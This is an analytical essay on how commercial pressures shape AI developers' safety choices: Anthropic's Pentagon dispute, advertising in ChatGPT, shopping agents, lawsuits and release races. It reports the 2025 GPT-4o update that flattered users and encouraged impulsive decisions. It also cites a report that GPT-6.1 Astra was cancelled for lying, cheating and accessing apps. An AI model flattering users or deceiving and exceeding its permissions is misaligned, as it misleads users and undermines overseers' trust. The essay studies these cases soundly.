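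In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei called these protections "safety theater". That judgement came from a competitor who had just lost the customer, and it was too harsh. OpenAI runs filters that can block a request, which Anthropic's bans in Claude Gov never could. But OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the Pentagon's own rules. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of a certain weapon, OpenAI's clause would no longer cover it, while Anthropic's ban would still apply.

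xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February. Google followed in April with a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose, according to The Information. That agreement reportedly describes Google's models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions, so the description reads more like a statement of intent than a limit Google could enforce.

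These agreements suggest that Anthropic could have kept some of its wording if it had given up the final say. On paper, the companies agree more about dangerous uses than the public dispute implied. They differ over who decides whether a particular use is prohibited, and Anthropic was the only one to lose its military business over that question.

### Customers and staff take sides

Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's U.S. App Store on February 28, the day after the ban. U.S. users deleted the ChatGPT app that day at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. These figures describe a few unusual days. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and some people probably downloaded Claude simply because it was in the news.

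Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to hold to the same two limits. Some also went to court in San Francisco, where 38 employees of major AI companies, acting in a personal capacity, warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's risks. Their employers signed Pentagon agreements anyway, though staff opinion may have encouraged OpenAI to tighten its terms on surveillance.

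The D.C. Circuit received 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and only one, Thayer's, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, retired military officers, 149 former judges and trade associations. The count is a poor measure of public opinion, since people who agreed with the government could leave the argument to its lawyers. But the trade associations had a commercial reason to object. Their members told the San Francisco court about cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic.

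### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The lost contract, worth up to $200 million, was small relative to Anthropic's revenue even when the company made its decision. Spread evenly over two years, it came to at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.5% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion. The company has since grown, and at its third-quarter pace of about $185 million a day, it earns $200 million in little more than one day.

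The designation put far more revenue at risk than the contract itself. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If its fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. A loss of $2 billion to $5 billion would be 4% to 10% of that.

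Hegseth's order to contractors could have done even more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on them for computing power and much of its sales. Read literally, the order would have required them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic might not have survived as an independent company if all three had chosen the Pentagon.

None of that happened, mainly because Lin suspended the measures on March 26, less than four weeks after Trump announced the ban. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the dispute. At least one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

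Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is hard to check. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, which rules out a crippling loss, but sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, because it needed to convince the courts that it was suffering serious harm.

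The government argued that Anthropic was doing well, citing its rising valuation. Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company. The D.C. Circuit took a different view in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

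Anthropic may still lose customers because of the September ruling. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it cheaper to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project.

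Elsewhere in government, Anthropic recovered quickly. By April it was discussing its Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. The GSA discount and the health department's plan to keep buying Claude followed in October. But the Pentagon's public position did not soften. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael posted in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

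Anthropic still sees political backlash as a risk, and warned investors about it in October 2026, Axios reported. A hostile government can hurt a developer's finances even if it buys little, because it can scare away other customers.

### The choice facing the next supplier

Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national ...". The 2018 law gives the heads of other agencies the same power, so a health secretary could in principle use it against a developer whose model refuses certain medical questions.

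The law requires an agency head to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude, so these requirements may not protect a supplier much in practice.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year, including $25 million from the Pentagon and $200 million from companies that also do defence work. If it refuses a contract term and the Pentagon buys elsewhere, it loses 2.5% of its revenue. If the Pentagon also designates it a risk and it loses half its revenue from those companies (the low end of Anthropic's estimate), the total loss is 12.5%. A developer that was already losing money might accept the term because of the threat alone.

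Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because the Pentagon supplied a tiny part of its income and private customers were buying more every month. It could also pay for long lawsuits in two courts. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would have had neither advantage. Broad commercial revenue therefore seems to have made it easier for Anthropic to keep a safety limit, at least against one government customer, although it also gave the government a source of income to threaten.

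A developer that wants to keep such a limit is better off settling it before the customer depends on the model. Anthropic had its bans in place from the start, but the Pentagon changed its policy after Claude had become part of its work, when a disagreement was more disruptive for both sides. A developer could also build the limit into the service, as OpenAI did with its filters, and rely less on the customer's promise. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a technical limit might count as manipulation even more clearly than a contract term does.

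Whether Anthropic should have kept quiet is less clear. Lin found that its public criticism provoked the punishment. If so, another company might hold the same limit in private and lose only the contract. But the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term was enough, in which case silence would not have helped, and the company would have missed out on the public support it gained.

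This one case may not generalise to other developers. The dispute took place during a war, with an administration that already disliked Anthropic's politics, and Anthropic won an injunction before most of the damage could occur. Its refusal also does not seem to have restricted the military much, since the Pentagon still has models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on terms that leave most decisions to the government.

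## What does the consumer business reward?

Consumers have even less bargaining power than small businesses. They influence a developer only in large numbers, through what they click, rate, renew and cancel. For example, many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Developers watch these signals closely, but the fact that someone liked a product does not show that it helped them.

### Subscriptions and their limits

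OpenAI offers ChatGPT to individuals in the United States on four main plans. The more expensive ones include Dots, personal agents that keep working on a task after the user closes the app.

| Plan | Monthly price | Advertisements | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | No |
| Go | $8 | Yes | No |
| Plus | $20 | No | Yes |
| Pro | From $100 | No | Yes |

OpenAI also announced a $500-a-month plan in September 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

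Subscriptions reward developers for getting customers to renew. Like a business seat, a subscription brings in the same fee however much the customer uses it, so the developer has no direct reason to prolong conversations. But the developer cannot see how much an answer helped a customer, so it may come to measure value by how often people return, even on a plan without advertisements. It can track return visits, and people who use a product every day are presumably less likely to cancel.

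Usage limits give the developer a second way to earn money from subscribers, who may upgrade when they reach them. After launching GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI found that it had undercounted most users' consumption. When it corrected the error, it told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra model and 25% faster on Sol, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. An Astra allowance that had lasted seven hours would now last five. The monthly price had not changed, so a subscriber who missed the announcement might have noticed only that the limit came sooner.

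### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" that moved resources to improving ChatGPT and delayed advertising, along with agents for health and shopping, PPC Land reported. OpenAI announced the advertisements six weeks later, and Altman cited the cost of running AI for people who prefer not to pay.

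The U.S. test began on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI chooses an advertisement by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user has responded to. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a grocery delivery service. The advertisement appears below the answer and is labeled as sponsored.

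OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the limits on its advertising. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not anyone's conversations or personal details. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Users can delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. People on the Free plan can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages a day.

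OpenAI also promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anyone can check whether ads are labeled, but this promise is harder to verify. A researcher could put the same thousand questions to a free account and a Plus account and compare which products the answers recommend. That would show whether an advertiser had paid to influence the answers, but not whether OpenAI had gradually trained all its models to bring up shopping slightly more often because shopping conversations earn more.

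OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. This commitment is useful but narrow, because a company could follow its wording while trying to make people visit more often or ask more questions about products.

How advertisers pay affects which of these a developer would want. OpenAI at first sold advertisements by the view, and the price fell from $60 to $25 per thousand views within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). Charging by the view rewards attention, because a user who sends twice as many messages can see twice as many advertisements. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. If 1,000 views produce ten clicks at $2.50 each, OpenAI earns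 $25, the same as it would by selling the views. Doubling the clicks would earn it $50 from conversations of the same length. The newer pricing therefore gives OpenAI less reason to keep people talking and more reason to lead them to a purchase.

### How large is the advertising business?

OpenAI reported an advertising run rate of $1 billion on August 31, less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) also reports tens of thousands of advertisers, availability in more than 40 countries and more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The run rate reached $2 billion in November.

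On December 3, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a larger figure, which then circulated widely. She said that advertising had reached a $3 billion annual run rate on Cyber Monday, the busiest online shopping day of the year. The figure is that day's ad sales, about $8.2 million, multiplied by 365. In the clip that Ammon News quotes, Friar said "I don't want to oversell it" and that the rate would take time to become steady.

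The $2 billion figure is a better guide. It is about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate and less than $2 a year for each weekly user, compared with $240 a year from a Plus subscriber. The average understates what advertising earns from the people who see it, because it includes subscribers who see no ads and users in countries where OpenAI does not sell ads. OpenAI could still stop advertising today without losing much revenue.

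It might find that harder in a few years. In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. If sales grew steadily between the milestones, the year's total will be about $900 million. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes how the company is trying to attract advertisers with new tools and lower prices. Days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

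A company that is missing its forecast and has doubtful customers will want more prominent or more persuasive advertisements. OpenAI has said it will add new formats and explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. It also wants employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than on gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). None of this breaks the promises of January 2026, but it makes them harder to keep.

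### Why Claude carries no advertisements

Five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives several reasons. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are about sensitive or deeply personal matters. Developers also do not fully understand how the goals they set in training shape a model's behaviour, so a commercial goal could have unintended effects.

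Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would go through possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate advertisements would encourage the company to maximise the time people spend with Claude, even though the most useful answer may be short. It adds that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it.

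The last argument is the most persuasive, because it doesn't assume that OpenAI is insincere. OpenAI's current rules bar advertisements near health topics, which addresses most of the sleep example. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI would keep those rules after a quarter of poor financial results.

However, Anthropic gives up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and it does not have a billion free users to support. It also used the decision to attract customers, running a Super Bowl commercial that mocked assistants with ads. Anthropic acknowledges that other companies might reasonably choose differently and says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy. People who cannot afford a subscription may be better off with a good free assistant that shows ads than with one that has no ads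 but stops after a few messages.

Google has a large advertising business and could easily follow OpenAI. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026), but that statement leaves it largely free to add them later.

### When the agent does the shopping

Sellers use advertisements to persuade shoppers, who can ignore them. A shopping agent may choose the product for the shopper, which gives sellers a reason to influence the agent.

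OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on AI agents, in September 2026 and extended them to Plus subscribers on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In the United States, subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

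The main rival is Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the cheaper access to Dots as part of that competition. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, so it may find it natural to charge sellers instead of users.

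A conflict of interest arises when a seller pays the agent's developer. Suppose one shop sells a television for $400, and another sells the same television for $410 and pays the developer a 3% commission. The user saves $10 if the agent picks the first shop, but the developer earns $12.30 if it picks the second. Two such purchases a month would earn the developer more than a $20 monthly subscription. Asking the user to approve each purchase helps only a little, because someone who delegated the search has probably not seen the $400 offer.

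OpenAI has already taken money from sellers. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout was one factor in how ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product. OpenAI justified this as a convenience to users, which it may have been, but it also favoured the merchants who paid.

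Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases. Under its rule, the user, not an advertiser, should start any dealing with an outside company. That excludes unrequested product placement, but Anthropic could still collect a commission on a purchase the user starts. A stronger rule would forbid commissions or require Anthropic to pass them on to the user, or at least require the agent to disclose them before the user approves the purchase.

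### The update that flattered its users

Even without advertisers, a developer can end up with a model that serves people badly by giving users what they appear to like. This can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers refine a model by having it write many answers, scoring them and adjusting it to produce more of what scores well. The scores come from several sources, called reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes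 the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It put the users' approval ahead of the experts' impressions and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

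OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The model praised poor ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained publicly within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try new versions earlier and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. These changes address the failure but not the commercial problem, which is that users had preferred the worse model in the comparison.

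### Do people prefer a model that agrees with them?

Experiments suggest that this preference is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

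The last result matters most for a developer's incentives. If people return to the chatbot that gives them worse advice, a company that measures success by return visits will favour that chatbot. The study measured only what people said they intended to do after a short exchange, not whether they apologised to anyone or kept using the product. It also tested models from 2025, so its percentages do not describe GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

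*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people, whichever group they were in.

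This finding does not establish that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and participants averaged only about five minutes a day. The finding still gives developers a reason to treat very heavy use as a possible warning sign, whereas a business paid by the view would count it as a success.

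### Would unhappy subscribers leave?

One objection is that a company cannot profit for long from a product that harms its customers. Subscribers can cancel in any month, Gemini and Claude are easy to download, and a reputation for flattery or intrusive advertising would drive people to them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of the complaints, and in December 2025 it prioritized improving ChatGPT over selling advertisements in it. Subscribers also pay for correct answers, and a model that praises a bad business plan will eventually cost them money.

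This argument works well for harms that people notice and dislike, but less well when they enjoy what harms them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and replaced GPT-4o with it in August 2025. So many users protested at losing the warmer model that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The protesters were probably a small minority, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement in January 2026. But their protest shows that subscribers can also punish a company for making a model less flattering.

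OpenAI felt that pressure more broadly in October 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (*New York Times*) that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful, and the goal is compatible with OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent. But it still rewards staff for bringing people back every day, whether or not they need to use ChatGPT.

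Cancellations are also a poor signal of rare but severe harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At 1 billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. Most of them were presumably distressed before they turned to ChatGPT, and a good answer could help them. But if ChatGPT served them all badly and they all left, OpenAI's revenue would barely change.

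### Lawsuits over harm to users

Courts can make developers pay damages for harms that don't reduce their sales. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had deepened their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

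OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued the company in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

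OpenAI introduced some of those protections, its parental controls, in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. A parent can link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and giving those who seem to be under 18 a more restricted version. The estimate matters because teenagers can avoid the restrictions by lying about their birthday or opening an account that no parent knows about. It will also wrongly restrict some adults, who then have to prove their age.

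The suits seem to have changed OpenAI's product long before any verdict, though regulators and newspapers were also pressuring the company. The suits came too late for the people whose families are suing, and they may also come too late to govern the models in question, since OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT before Florida filed its complaint.

State consumer-protection laws generally allow a penalty for each violation, so the financial threat depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a court found 20,000 violations at $5,000 each, OpenAI would owe $100 million, slightly less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the court instead counted each of a million young users as a separate violation, the total at the same rate would be $5 billion, half of that quarter's revenue. OpenAI cannot predict which way a court will count, and that uncertainty may make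 it more careful than a predictable fine would.

Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal messages about what it knew and when. This matters more to OpenAI now because, as Forlini reports, it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and will have to describe its legal risks to investors. An executive who wants to overrule a tester's doubts and launch on time has to consider how that decision would look in court.

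The states' main claim could also discourage developers from making safety commitments. The states accuse OpenAI of describing ChatGPT as safer than it was, and a company can avoid that charge by making its product safer or, more cheaply, by promising less. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to publish fewer commitments, which would leave parents with less to rely on and outsiders with less to hold the company to. Suits that allege a defective design, such as the Raine family's, don't create this incentive because a company can't avoid them by promising less.

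## Does competition for customers hurry releases?

A developer can lose customers to a rival's better model within weeks, while a lawsuit over a harmful model usually comes months or years after launch. Competition may therefore push a developer to finish testing sooner, even if it takes the risks seriously. Researchers described this problem years before anyone sold a modern chat assistant.

### The race argument

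*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

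A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, the others each get 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At enmity 0 they don't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but if it was going to win anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. Each team keeps cutting until the two effects balance. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Write *s* for the safety level, *e* for enmity, *n* for the number of teams and μ for the highest possible capability. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The same cut costs the team its size divided by *n*, because the team already had a 1 in *n*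 chance of winning. The two sides balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.)

With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
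| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about each other's progress all raise the risk here. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take precautions, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay in front. AI companies know a good deal about each other's models, because outsiders test them soon after release. For example, the research group Epoch AI compared Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real work and published the results on November 17, 2026, within days of Astra's launch, according to its *Our latest work*.

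The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first powerful AI ends the race. Today's developers launch a new model every few months and can recover from coming second. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the argument to ordinary companies that each try to stay ahead in a race with no finishing line. They call this a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest.

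Drug makers also profit from being first, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and informed customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, because customers struggle to judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on other people. They also point out that some collective action problems are good for the public. For example, a price war hurts sellers but helps their customers.

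### An invented example with two developers

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model nearly ready. Each can test its model for longer or release it early. The table shows what each would earn, with Alpha's figure first. All the numbers are invented.

| | Beta tests longer | Beta releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests longer** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Alpha releases early** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

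If Beta tests longer, Alpha earns 13 by releasing early and 10 by testing longer too. If Beta releases early, Alpha earns 7 by releasing early and 5 by testing longer. Alpha earns more by releasing early whatever Beta does, and the same is true of Beta. Both therefore release early and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested longer.

Now suppose that early release also carries an expected penalty, L, for lawsuits, lost customers or the cost of withdrawing a faulty model. A 5% chance of losing 60 is an expected penalty of 3. Subtracting L from every early release changes the outcome as follows:

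- If L is below 2, early release is still always better.
- If L is between 2 and 3, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other. At 2.5, Alpha earns 10.5 by releasing early against a careful Beta, which beats 10, but only 4.5 against a hasty one, which is worse than 5.
- If L is above 3, testing longer is always better.

In the middle range, trusting a competitor to test longer gives a company more reason to release early. At a penalty of 2.5, Alpha should release early if it thinks Beta is more than 50% likely to test longer. Askell and colleagues generally expect trust to help companies cooperate, but they make an exception for situations like this.

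Trust does help if customers are wary of a model that only one company has rushed. If a lone early release earns 9 instead of 13 in the first table, with no penalty, Alpha prefers to match Beta's choice, so it will test longer if it is more than two-thirds confident that Beta will too. Anthropic seems to see a pause in AI development in roughly these terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

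### What the example leaves out

Alpha and Beta choose only once, while real developers compete again at every launch. A company that expects its rival to retaliate next time has more reason to be careful now, so the example probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. On the other hand, the example assumes that each company can see what the other did. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tested for long enough, and the company itself may cut testing too much by mistake.

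The example also counts testing only as a delay. But some tests find faults that would have annoyed paying customers, and fixing them makes the product worth more, so even a developer that cares only about profit may want to test longer for them. Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies are driven by profit alone, but they assume it partly to examine a bad case.

The payoffs in the table leave out harm to outsiders. If an early release does 20 units of damage to people who buy nothing from either company, the payoffs stay the same unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay. A penalty just above 3 would make Alpha test longer, but it might be far less than the damage.

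Most importantly, the numbers are based on the assumption that being first is an advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they cite others who argue that latecomers often do better. An AI developer that waits a month can see which features customers liked in its rival's model, but it cannot get back the contracts that customers signed with the rival in the meantime.

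### Why delay is costly

A finished model loses its novelty quickly. Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or roughly 47% every three months. Estimates vary a lot with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies with yearly declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, or about 25% to 82% every three months.

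A developer that waits three months to launch a model loses the revenue it would have earned in those months, not 47% of the model's revenue. Prices fall whether it launches or not, so by the fourth month it would have been selling at the lower price anyway. Suppose a model could earn $100 million a month at today's prices, the volume of work stays the same, and the developer has to match falling market prices. A three-month delay then costs it about $220 million. When it launches, it starts at $53 million a month, the same as it would have been earning without the delay.

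Even that may overstate the loss. Customers usually buy more when prices fall, and if they bought twice as much, the $53 million would become $106 million. The developer's running costs probably fall too. The price of the newest model also falls less than the price of a given score. The latest flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic cost only a fifth less than their predecessors, because customers pay extra for abilities they could not buy earlier. A developer that used the delay to improve its model might still charge a flagship price.

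The bigger danger is that a rival offers those abilities first. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its model would soon be competing with models that are nearly free to use. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to customers who disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Releasing those Opus models sooner would hardly have helped, because the trouble was that customers did not like them enough.

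### Signs of haste

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale in mid-November. If it hadn't cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have sold three flagship models within about three months.

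A fast release schedule leaves less room for a test that overruns, since each delay runs into the next launch. But it does not prove that the tests were short, because a developer can test one model while training the next, and a small update may need less testing than a new design. The recent price cuts are even weaker evidence of short tests, because they show nothing about testing.

The clearest evidence on testing time dates back to April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain some of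 the difference, since software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But it answers the tester's point less well, because automated tests look for dangers that someone has already thought of. The newspaper's report also cannot establish how long OpenAI tested GPT-6.

*The State of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who joined and left Anthropic in 2026, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This is one person's view, but Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety.

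### The commercial case for automating AI research

According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business is its plan to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people driving each step. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point and may never do so, but that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

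Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though this doesn't mean they make progress eight times as fast. Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

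Doubling the pace of development is a large advantage in a close race. If two companies start level and one doubles its pace through automation, after 12 months it will have done work that takes the other two years. The slower company could not catch up by working longer hours, so it has to automate too. If both do, neither gains a lead, and each has half as long to study one model before the next arrives. Alpha and Beta face the same incentives, though AI can also speed up safety research, which would recover some of the lost time.

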